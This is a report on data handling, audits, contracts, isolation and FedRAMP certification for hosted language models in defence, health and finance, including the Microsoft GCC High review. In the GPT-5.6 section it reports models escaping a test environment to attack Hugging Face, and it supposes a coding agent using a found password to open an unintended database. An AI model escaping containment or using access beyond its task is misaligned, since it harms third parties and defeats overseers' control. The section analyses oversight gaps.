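# Hosted and self-run language models for defence, health and finance: what certifications, privacy terms and air-gapped deployment provide

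## Three kinds of assurance: audits, contracts and technical isolation

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Most organisations use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The customer's software reaches it over a network, usually through an API (a programming interface). The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The choice matters most to organisations that hold sensitive information about other people or the state, because every prompt to a hosted model passes through machines they do not control.

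Such organisations must account for that in ways that differ by sector. A US defence contractor must show that its own systems meet federal security requirements, as does any cloud service to which it sends controlled unclassified information (government information that is not secret but that contractors must protect). For a cloud service, this usually means FedRAMP certification, the government's security approval. A US hospital must show that it has its own safeguards and a business associate agreement (BAA), the contract that health privacy law requires, with any supplier that handles its patients' data. A bank in the European Union must show its supervisors that it can oversee its technology suppliers and leave them without losing control of its operations.

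Providers offer these buyers audits of their security controls and contracts covering what they will do with the data. Some buyers can also use isolation, which means arranging the machines so that certain kinds of access are technically impossible. How much assurance each provides depends on where copies of a prompt can exist.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a clerk at a clinic pastes a discharge letter into an office application and asks for a summary. Before anything leaves the building, the application's history holds a copy, and the clinic's own logs may hold another. Some of these local records still reach the provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps transcripts of sessions in apps such as its coding tool for six years unless the customer has set another period, according to its documentation, *API and data retention*. Customers can retrieve these transcripts through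 a compliance interface.

The application encrypts the letter and sends it to the network edge, the outermost machines that accept traffic from the internet. A machine there, which may belong to another company, has to decrypt the request to process it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its documentation that it uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption inside the chosen region for requests to its dedicated US and EU addresses.

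The letter then goes to the servers that run the model and stays in their working memory while the model computes an answer. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists AES-256 encryption for stored data and TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit. Both are strong and standard, but neither protects the letter during processing, when the software needs the decrypted text. An administrator with deep enough access to an ordinary server could in principle read it then.

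During that computation the model produces large tables of intermediate numbers, called key/value tensors. Providers keep these for a while in a prompt cache because the next request often begins with the same text (for example, the same letter with a second question), and reusing them avoids computing them again. The cached numbers are derived from the letter, so a careful buyer counts them as a copy, even though the cache does not contain the letter as text.

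The provider may also save the prompt and the answer in abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps for a time to detect misuse. OpenAI's logs can also include metadata about the content, such as labels assigned by classifiers (programs that sort text into categories).

The provider stores other copies because the customer asked for them, often without thinking of them as copies. If the clerk uploads the letter as a file, or the application uses a feature that remembers the conversation, the provider has to store data for the feature to work. OpenAI calls this application state. Its Responses API, one of the main interfaces to its models, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

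Finally, the model may call on connected tools, such as a web search or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside data and services. A third party then holds whatever the model sends, under its own rules. Even when the model only fetches a web page, the site's publisher may record the address. The answer then goes back to the clerk, and the same list of places applies to it, because a summary of a discharge letter is about as sensitive as the letter.

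How long the copies last varies by provider and feature. OpenAI and Anthropic document these periods for customers without a special arrangement:

| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machine that ran the model | In memory until the cache expires |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | None by default; 30 days for models such as Claude Fable 5.2; up to 2 years for flagged content |
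| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a set expiry date | Until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Containers in which the model runs code | Until the container expires | Up to 30 days |
| Connected outside tools | The third party's policy | The third party's policy |

The company responsible for the copies of a customer's data also depends on how the customer accesses the model. When a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic is the data processor. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many firms, Amazon is the data processor, so the buyer has to consult Amazon's terms instead.

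### What an audit attests

Buyers will see the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report more often than any other audit document. The Journal of Accountancy (2026), the magazine of the American accountants' body AICPA, describes SOC reports as examinations in which certified public accountants evaluate a service company's controls over customer data. A control is any fixed measure against a risk, such as a rule that departing staff lose their accounts within a day. According to an older article in the same magazine, a SOC 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls suitable, and the accountant's opinion on both.

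*SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that a Type 1 auditor judges whether controls are suitably designed on a single date, while a Type 2 auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. For the rule about departing staff, a Type 1 auditor examines the procedure, and a Type 2 auditor also samples people who left and checks when their accounts closed. Type 2 is therefore much better evidence, although it still describes the past. Either type can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory, so a report may leave out privacy.

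A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion. Sales pages often list SOC 2 among a provider's certificates, but the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* reminds accountants that it is not a certification. The opinion can include reservations, and the buyer has to read it to find out.

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems, which are the procedures by which an organisation identifies its risks, assigns someone to each and checks its own measures. A certification body audits the system and normally returns every year of the certificate's three-year life. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same idea to AI. VDE Verlag's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* summarises it as requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system in organisations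 that sell or use AI. The certification company SAI Assurance writes in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* that the standard offers a way to manage AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

None of the three documents measures how accurate a model's answers are or how safely it behaves, so a provider could hold all three and still sell a model that invents a drug dose. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* makes the same point about SOC reports, which focus on IT controls. Sensiba is an audit firm that sells an additional AI review, but its description of the gap is right. Auditors have begun to address this gap. In October 2026 the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on a certification that the partners present as the first comprehensive independent review of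 business risk from AI systems, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, tests behaviour. According to Sensiba, an accredited auditor reviews code, configuration and logs, and the agent must undergo thousands of adversarial prompts. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, and comments are due by January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

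The weak point of any such audit is that the provider chooses and pays the auditor. In February 2026, accountants warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that software vendors' push for quick, cheap reports could cause the profession to lose its objectivity. A month later, in *Delve*, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026) accused the compliance start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms then rubber-stamped. According to TechInformed, Delve denied this, replying that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and four days later offered free re-audits.

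According to press reports, Delve had handled the earlier certification of LiteLLM, whose software passes prompts from an application to a choice of many models. LiteLLM went through the process again with another compliance company, Vanta, and announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Customers who had relied on the earlier paperwork could do little except wait or leave. They normally have no contract with the auditor, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

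Other accountants check the auditors through peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan, starting in June 2026, to single out the reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. This should help, but slowly. A buyer can do more by asking for the full report before signing and checking its dates, the systems it covers, the failures the auditor recorded and who the auditor was.

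### What a contract promises

A contract obliges the provider to handle data in specified ways and gives the customer a legal claim if it does not. Hardly anyone checks compliance from day to day, and a customer cannot see from outside whether a provider has deleted a log. A large bank may negotiate a right to inspect, but a small clinic generally accepts the standard terms. After a breach, the customer can terminate the contract, seek damages up to any cap it sets, and complain to a regulator, but these remedies cannot undo the leak of a record.

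The wording matters a great deal, because buyers often run together three promises that protect against different things.

*No training* means that the provider will not use the customer's data to improve its models. Otherwise, a later model might reproduce a patient's details to a stranger. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since March 1, 2023, except for customers who opt in to training. The rule does not cover storage, and OpenAI still keeps API customers' prompts in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

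*No retention* means that the provider keeps no copy once it has answered. Under Anthropic's version, zero data retention (ZDR), the company does not store prompts or responses at rest after it returns the response, except for flagged content and where legal duties require it. This helps against a later break-in or court order because there is no stored log to steal or hand over.

*No human review* means that no employee or contractor of the provider will look at the content, which may be what a law firm or a psychiatrist cares about most. A provider can promise this and still store all of the content. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

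So an ordinary OpenAI API customer has only the first promise, and a customer on Private Retention has the first and third. Zero retention comes closest to covering all three, because staff cannot read or train on data the provider has not kept. Automated checks can still run on a prompt while it is being processed. If a clinic asks whether its data is "private", a salesperson may truthfully say yes even if only one of these promises applies.

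### What isolation prevents

Technical isolation makes some access impossible, so the buyer relies less on the provider's conduct. The simplest form is an air-gapped system, which has no network connection to the outside. Data and updates move only by physical transfer or over a controlled one-way link. If the clinic runs an open-weight model on such a machine, the discharge letter never reaches an outside company's edge, cache or logs. An on-premises machine, one at the customer's own site, provides less isolation if it stays online, because its software may still send error reports or call outside tools until someone blocks those connections.

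Confidential computing attempts something similar on someone else's computer. The hardware keeps data in working memory encrypted from the machine's operator, even during use, and can prove which software is running before the customer sends anything. Customer-held encryption keys, which OpenAI offers its business customers, give the customer some control over stored copies, but the model still has to compute on decrypted text.

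The buyer's own engineers can test an air gap by tracing every cable and looking for radio links, and they can record the traffic that leaves an on-premises server. With confidential computing, they check the isolation cryptographically and must trust the chip's manufacturer. If isolation fails, the buyer must usually find and contain the leak alone, with no provider to compensate it for the damage. Isolation also does not protect against a malicious employee who has a valid password.

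### The buyer's own share

Cloud providers call the division of security work between them and their customers shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the servers and the model service, while the customer is responsible for its own accounts, settings and users. SOC 2 reports usually list the controls that customers must operate themselves, and the auditor's opinion may not hold for a customer that doesn't operate them. For example, OpenAI supplies multi-factor login, single sign-on and staff roles, but a clinic's administrator has to set them up and close the accounts of staff who leave.

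Settings are the harder part, because using a single feature can remove protections the contract provides. For customers who have signed Anthropic's BAA and turned on its health-data configuration, the API rejects most requests that use a feature the agreement doesn't cover. For customers with ZDR, such requests succeed, and Anthropic treats them as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. A developer working under ZDR who turns on code execution to draw a chart therefore agrees to retention of up to 30 days, possibly without the compliance officer's knowledge.

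Even the stricter setting leaves gaps that the customer has to watch for. Developers can give Claude a schema, a template that fixes the form of its answers, but Anthropic caches schemas separately, without the protection that prompts receive. If a developer lists patients' names in the schema as permitted values, that health information lacks the protection too. Neither arrangement covers consumer plans, so neither applies when a doctor pastes the letter into a personal Claude account.

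A clinic that runs an open-weight model itself takes on, in addition to its own responsibilities, those the provider would have handled, including security updates, access logs, backups and the disposal of old disks.

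## ChatGPT and the US government's cloud security certification

A SOC 2 auditor examines controls that the provider has chosen and described. The US government sets the requirements for the cloud services its own agencies use, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. It is meant to let agencies share one security assessment of a product instead of each starting from scratch.

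### From a list of controls to an agency's approval

The requirements come from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. FedRAMP selects from it a minimum set of controls, called a baseline, for a given level of sensitivity. The baselines in FedRAMP's current rules include controls on managing accounts, limiting failed logins and allowing remote access (FedRAMP, 2026).

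The provider puts these controls in place, records how it meets each one, and hires an independent assessor to test them. As with SOC 2, the provider picks the assessor, but only from those FedRAMP recognises. For most certifications, the assessor must have finished within the three months before the application. The provider then sends FedRAMP a package describing the service, with evidence for each requirement. Within the seven days before sending it, the provider must have confirmed that the package matches the current service. If FedRAMP is satisfied, it certifies the service and marks it as certified in a public catalogue, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

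Each agency that wants to use a certified service must still approve it. Agency officials read the package, weigh the risk to their own data and sign an Authorization to Operate. On the older agency path, however, one agency has to sponsor the provider and sign its authorization before FedRAMP certifies the service. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" too. It changed the word to "certification" to end the confusion between the two decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The defence department grades cloud services separately, by Impact Level, and contractors have further duties.

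### The 20x route and the four classes

The older type of certification, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue. It relies on long written descriptions, and FedRAMP describes it as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on filed paperwork. The newer type, 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, replaces much of that writing with Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a result the provider must demonstrate, such as restricting network traffic, logging changes or replacing passwords with safer login methods.

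The indicator on network traffic is an example. Under Rev5, a provider might write several pages about its firewall policy, and an assessor would compare them with a sample of settings. Under 20x, the provider writes a program that compares the settings of the running servers with the intended ones and reports any difference. The program keeps running after certification, so if someone loosens a firewall rule in March, the change should show up that month rather than at the next annual assessment.

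The 2026 rules also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. The intended uses given below for Classes B and C come from ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

| Class | Former level | Intended use | Automated checks per indicator under 20x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Entry point for providers that plan to reach a higher class | Optional |
| B | Low | Light or small-scale use outside essential work | At least one, recommended |
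| C | Moderate | Common enterprise services, including agency-wide use | At least two, required |
| D | High | Data whose loss could do severe harm | At least four, required |

Class A is much weaker than the word "certified" suggests. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months if it also addresses seven of the indicators and some reporting rules. Review of the package by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional. An agency that relies on a Class A certificate may therefore be relying mostly on the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report that any private customer could request.

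FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives the dates of the changeover. Applications for 20x Class A opened on August 3, 2026, and those for Classes B and C on August 31. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. It has not yet granted a 20x Class D certification, but it published proposed requirements for a pilot on October 15, according to its changelog.

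### OpenAI's route to certification

OpenAI started before most of these rules existed. In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI services, according to GSA. FedRAMP (2025) published the criteria on August 18. A service needed single sign-on and other enterprise features, separation of each customer's data, and either demand from at least five major agencies or the council's recommendation. Its provider also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the priority list on September 2, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November.

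It missed that date. FedRAMP could not meet providers during the government shutdown, which lasted from October 1 until mid-November. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists OpenAI as certified from January 9, 2026. This was probably the Low approval, since FedRAMP granted the first Moderate approvals in the 20x pilot only on March 6. OpenAI (2026) announced 20x Moderate for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, almost eight months after joining the priority list. GSA had promised that the new process would cut the wait from months to "a few weeks".

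FedRAMP renamed its levels in May, and Moderate became Class C. Since October 21, the Marketplace has also put the label "20x Pilot" on certificates like OpenAI's, to distinguish them from those earned under the finished rules. Those rules become mandatory for all providers on January 1, 2027, with a grace period that lasts until the first independent assessment a provider starts after that date. OpenAI can keep its pilot certificate until that assessment.

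### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers a separate version of OpenAI's products. API customers must send every request to a dedicated government address, and requests from a government account to the ordinary address return an error. An agency that already uses ChatGPT Enterprise needs a new workspace. OpenAI can copy conversations into it in a one-time migration, but not the files attached to them.

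OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* listed the supported features in late November 2026. Agencies can use all the main GPT models in the commercial API, but not OpenAI's specialised models for images, speech, transcription, real-time conversation and life science. In the browser, they get only the basic chat mode. Web search works offline, using OpenAI's stored copies of web pages, so it may miss recent changes. An official who needs today's version of a regulation has to find it separately and paste it in.

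The desktop application offers more, including the coding tool Codex, a mode for longer work tasks, plug-ins and automations. Most of these features are recent. According to an October version of the same page, OpenAI supported only the command-line version of Codex, in one specific release and with a special configuration file. OpenAI says it adds features by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes, so it can expand the certified product considerably without a new certification.

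The government version has the same no-training promise and retention policies as ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP does not require OpenAI to delete conversations after 30 days, although some customers seem to have assumed it does.

OpenAI's FedRAMP certification does not cover ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, which lack the access restrictions and feature controls of the government version. A hospital or bank that sees FedRAMP among OpenAI's credentials should therefore check which version it is buying. Similarly, Anthropic says in its FAQ for public-sector customers that Claude for Government has FedRAMP approval at the High level and that Claude Enterprise has none.

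### Google, Perplexity and Anthropic

Google's main AI product for agencies has a lower certification than OpenAI's. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* lists it as certified at Class B since January 21, 2026. Like OpenAI's, this certification came from the pilot.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has the strongest 20x certificate of the four companies. It was the second AI platform to gain FedRAMP priority, according to *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, November 2025). By February it had the equivalent of Class B. In early November 2026, about nine weeks after applications opened, it became the first company to earn Class C under the finished rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The certified product includes live web search, which OpenAI's government version still lacks.

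Anthropic appears to be behind only on FedRAMP's newer 20x route. Its 20x entry in the FedRAMP Marketplace lists a product in "Initial Implementation", with no certificate, stated class or agency authorizations. Agencies can already use Claude at the High level through Claude for Government, Amazon Bedrock in Amazon's government cloud, or Google's Vertex platform with its Assured Workloads controls. These approvals must have come through the older route, because no 20x service has reached Class D.

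| Service | Type of certification | Class | Certified since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | 20x pilot | C (Moderate) | January 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot | B (Low) | January 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | 20x, finished rules | C (Moderate) | Class C since about November 2026 |
| Anthropic's 20x product | 20x, in preparation | Not stated | Not certified |
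| Claude for Government | Older route | D (High) | Not stated |

The 20x programme is still small. On November 3, Will counted seven Class A certificates, 12 Class B pilots and 14 Class C pilots, which makes 34 with Perplexity's. By mid-November the FedRAMP Marketplace showed 39, about 7% of its 559 certified services. Nearly 100 more products had started the 20x process, so that share should rise quickly if FedRAMP can keep up with the reviews.

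### Speed and its costs

The old process was slow enough to do harm. FedRAMP's review of its own record (2025) reported that final approvals had been taking more than a year, at times nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had been approved in 13 years. Such delays are a nuisance for most software, but with language models they could leave agencies using something well behind what the public had. When Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* announced in June 2025 that agencies could use Claude for sensitive unclassified work in Amazon's government cloud, the approved model, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was about a year old. By contrast, agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one day after the public did.

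Supporters also argue that the long documents never gave much security, because a provider could describe a process well and then neglect it. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged that its messages about a 2025 emergency directive from the government's cybersecurity agency failed to reach certified providers because of badly kept inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now tests those inboxes. It also used the older process when it made the disputed decision to certify Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts.

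The case against speed rests partly on FedRAMP's own accounts of the pilots. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, which covers the Low level, reports 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP reviewed only 13 during the phase. The quality of the submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP had approved 12 services by the end of that phase, according to its timeline. Such a high pass rate could mean that the first applicants were well prepared or that the standard was low, and the published figures don't show which.

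The Moderate pilot, in which OpenAI took part, raises a more specific worry about how consistently assessors test. Assessors liked working closely with providers, but FedRAMP's recap of the pilot says they were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. If two assessors disagree about that, the same certificate can represent different amounts of testing. The pilot also let providers design their own ways of demonstrating security, and the finished rules keep much of that freedom. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that providers are now largely expected to define and justify their own methods. A company with good engineers may well choose better checks than a government template would, but a weaker company may automate the checks it knows it will pass, and reviewers may find that harder to spot with less written explanation to read.

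According to FedRAMP's guide to its redesigned Marketplace, the site no longer shows which agency authorized a service, when its annual assessments are due or how often other agencies have reused the package. It now includes a dated history of each certificate and clear notices when a provider is working under a corrective plan, which are probably more useful to a buyer than the details removed. But OpenAI's listing shows a single authorization, for a product available to everyone at the Department of Health and Human Services. FedRAMP admits that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products.

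The case for 20x seems stronger than the case against it for Class C and above, where outside assessment is compulsory and automated checks keep running. It is weaker for the pilot certificates, including OpenAI's, until those providers are assessed under the finished rules.

### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability and called it an unprecedented cyber incident. In August, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported that federal agencies had access to the GPT-5.6 models, including Sol.

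The article puts this "weeks after" the attack, which is a little misleading. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that agencies could use the models one day after their public release on July 9. Health department staff got them in late July. More importantly, OpenAI added the models under its existing certificate. A person familiar with the matter said that FedRAMP certifications apply to the cloud service listed on the Marketplace. A new model inside that service does not need its own certificate.

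Anthropic describes the scope the same way, saying that models are software components, not cloud services. This reading benefits both companies because it lets them release new models to agencies without waiting. It also fits the rules, which refer throughout to certifying a "cloud service offering". The one-day wait for GPT-5.6 is therefore due as much to what FedRAMP certifies as to how fast it reviews.

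OpenAI's controls can all work as its assessor found them while the model does something an agency would not have allowed. For example, an agency might ask GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, to repair a failing program, and the model might find a forgotten password in a configuration file and use it to open a database that nobody meant it to touch. This could happen even though the employee had logged in properly, the requests went to the government address over an encrypted connection, and the system logged each step.

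Some of the controls would limit the damage from a misbehaving model. Restrictions on network traffic reduce the number of machines it can reach, and logs help investigators afterwards. But none of the indicators measures how often a model exceeds its instructions, and assessors do not have to test for this. The models also escaped from a test environment that was a different system from the government service, so the service's certificate could be sound despite a serious failure in the company's research.

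FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack on July 23 by warning that companies with a certain approach to security had no place in the federal market. Nextgov/FCW presents this as a message to AI developers about testing new models, but according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), he was discussing companies that say they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. He wanted quicker repairs because AI can now find and use such flaws faster than people can respond. That is a reasonable demand of any cloud provider, but it covers only how well a service withstands attack and doesn't address what its own model might do.

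*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes a Trump administration review of GPT-5.6 before its release and calls it the first model from a leading US developer to reach the public through such a process. That review was separate from FedRAMP, and an agency cannot infer its findings from the Marketplace listing. The government remained interested in buying after the attack. In September, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, GSA and OpenAI agreed to waive the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for eligible federal, state, local and tribal governments and to halve their usage charges.

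The agency's own Authorization to Operate is therefore the remaining point at which an official can judge whether the model's behaviour suits a particular job. For example, the official could approve ChatGPT for drafting letters but refuse to let Codex run commands on the agency's servers. To decide well, the official would need evidence of how the model behaves when it has tools and permissions, which the certification package does not have to include.

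## Microsoft GCC High: a certificate granted despite reviewers' doubts

FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High even though its own reviewers had said for years that the certification package, which officials use to judge a cloud service, was incomplete. GCC High is a version of Office 365, including email and Teams, that Microsoft sells for sensitive government data. The Justice Department, whose files include court and law enforcement records, uses it, as do other agencies and defence contractors such as Boeing. Although GCC High is not a language model, hosted models go through the same programme, and their providers, like Microsoft, pay their assessors.

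### Four years of review

The fullest account, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, draws on internal documents and interviews with former reviewers. GCC High took the older agency path. An assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated it, the Justice Department approved it by early 2020, and FedRAMP received the package that April.

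FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data in transit. In a large cloud service, an email passes through several machines (one may scan it for malware and another store it), and software may decrypt and re-encrypt it along the way. So the reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show each stage and how the data is protected there. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happen. The reviewers then supplied a template, but former members of the team say Microsoft's diagrams were never as detailed as it had asked. They say Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

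John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blames the lack of a standard for the drawings. That would explain a failed first attempt better than it explains three years of failed attempts. The age of the software probably mattered more. Microsoft built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, and people who worked on the services told Dudley and Burke that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map how they fit together.

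In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but they still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, who had originally approved GCC High, agreed.

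Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems in those two, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, the reviewers reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

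According to the same summary, the team judged it "better value" to approve the service with conditions because a refusal would have affected several agencies that already used GCC High. FedRAMP did so on December 26, 2024, and attached a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

The reviewers could not tell whether data in GCC High was encrypted in transit. This was a serious gap to leave open, since agencies rely on FedRAMP's shared assessment.

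### The replies of Microsoft and the government

Microsoft responded the day the article appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, called the reporting flawed and described the review as comprehensive and exhaustive. He said that an approval with a list of remaining items to fix is standard practice, and that agencies' chief information officers can get the complete package through FedRAMP. He did not address the claim that the last team had examined only two services. A Microsoft spokesperson told Dudley and Burke that the company never received the team's late-2024 criticisms and has since met the conditions. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when Dudley and Burke read them to him.

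GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told them that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". On this view, FedRAMP should give agencies the information to decide for themselves, and the cover report served that purpose by describing the risks. But a White House memorandum from the summer of 2024 had called for much more, including rigorous reviews and checks of providers' encryption schemes. Agencies often lack the staff to study a package closely, and those already using GCC High could not easily leave it.

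### Why the checks failed

Microsoft used two assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both said privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, knowing that they might not want to put them in an official report about a paying client. Kratos denies the reviewer's account, saying that it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

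GSA maintains that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings. FedRAMP's use of a confidential channel suggests its staff were less sure. A former GSA official compared the system to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector, as ProPublica reported in August 2025.

Bergin fairly points out in Microsoft's defence that FedRAMP decides who may act as an assessor, yet refused to accept its assessors' answers. If it distrusted Kratos, it could have withdrawn the firm's recognition. The Justice Department relied on an assessor's report, and other agencies took the department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft also sold the product to defence contractors as meeting those standards before FedRAMP had approved it. Refusal became harder the longer FedRAMP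 delayed, and by 2024 some contractors feared that it would put them in breach of their contracts.

Rogers also had a personal stake, since she would have been the official responsible if hackers had broken into a service that only her department had vouched for. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there is "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions.

The small size of FedRAMP's staff was a factor from the start. The office could not keep up with applications, so many agencies reviewed products themselves. Dudley (2026) notes in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that the office was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The resulting cuts came after the approval and cannot explain it, but they weaken the follow-up on which a conditional approval depends.

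FedRAMP does threaten to withdraw certificates for clear-cut failings. In July 2026 it gave providers that had not answered a test message to their security inboxes until August 4 to file a corrective plan, or lose their certification the next day. That same month, Waterman condemned vendors for slow repair, one of the faults his own team had recorded in GCC High.

Language models could produce the same dependence faster. Dudley compares the discounts the government now gets on AI tools with the "free" security upgrades Microsoft offered it in the early 2020s. If a department's staff draft most of their letters with a cheap hosted model, its officials will find it hard to act on problems a reviewer reports two years later.

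### Engineers in China and their escorts

One of the unknown risks in GCC High concerned who maintained it. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (July 2025) revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain US defence cloud systems. These systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. The defence department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data, so Microsoft placed a "digital escort" with a security clearance between the engineer and the system.

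When a system needed work, an engineer in China opened a ticket and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met in a Teams call, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government system. One contractor advertised escort jobs from $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious.

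Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that a US employee reviewed requests. A former vice president said that audit logs could reveal problems. It is difficult to know whether any escorted engineer ever attacked a government system. The logs would help reconstruct an attack, but an escort who cannot understand the commands is unlikely to stop one.

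This arrangement passed repeated audits partly because of how Microsoft described it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft submitted to the defence department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way in, the plan says that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" when they request access. Microsoft did not mention that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. The department's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, but never directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign.

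An assessor can honestly pass a control like this. If the assessor samples 20 maintenance sessions and finds an escort with a valid clearance in each, the control works as written. The test doesn't require the assessor to ask where the engineer was or whether the escort understood the commands. A more demanding assessor would have had grounds to ask, because federal guidance on maintenance at government sites requires escorts to be technically qualified. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the defence department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

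Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High, even though the Justice Department bars non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. A Justice employee told Dudley and Burke that officials there learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft acknowledges that its written plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers but says it told officials before 2020.

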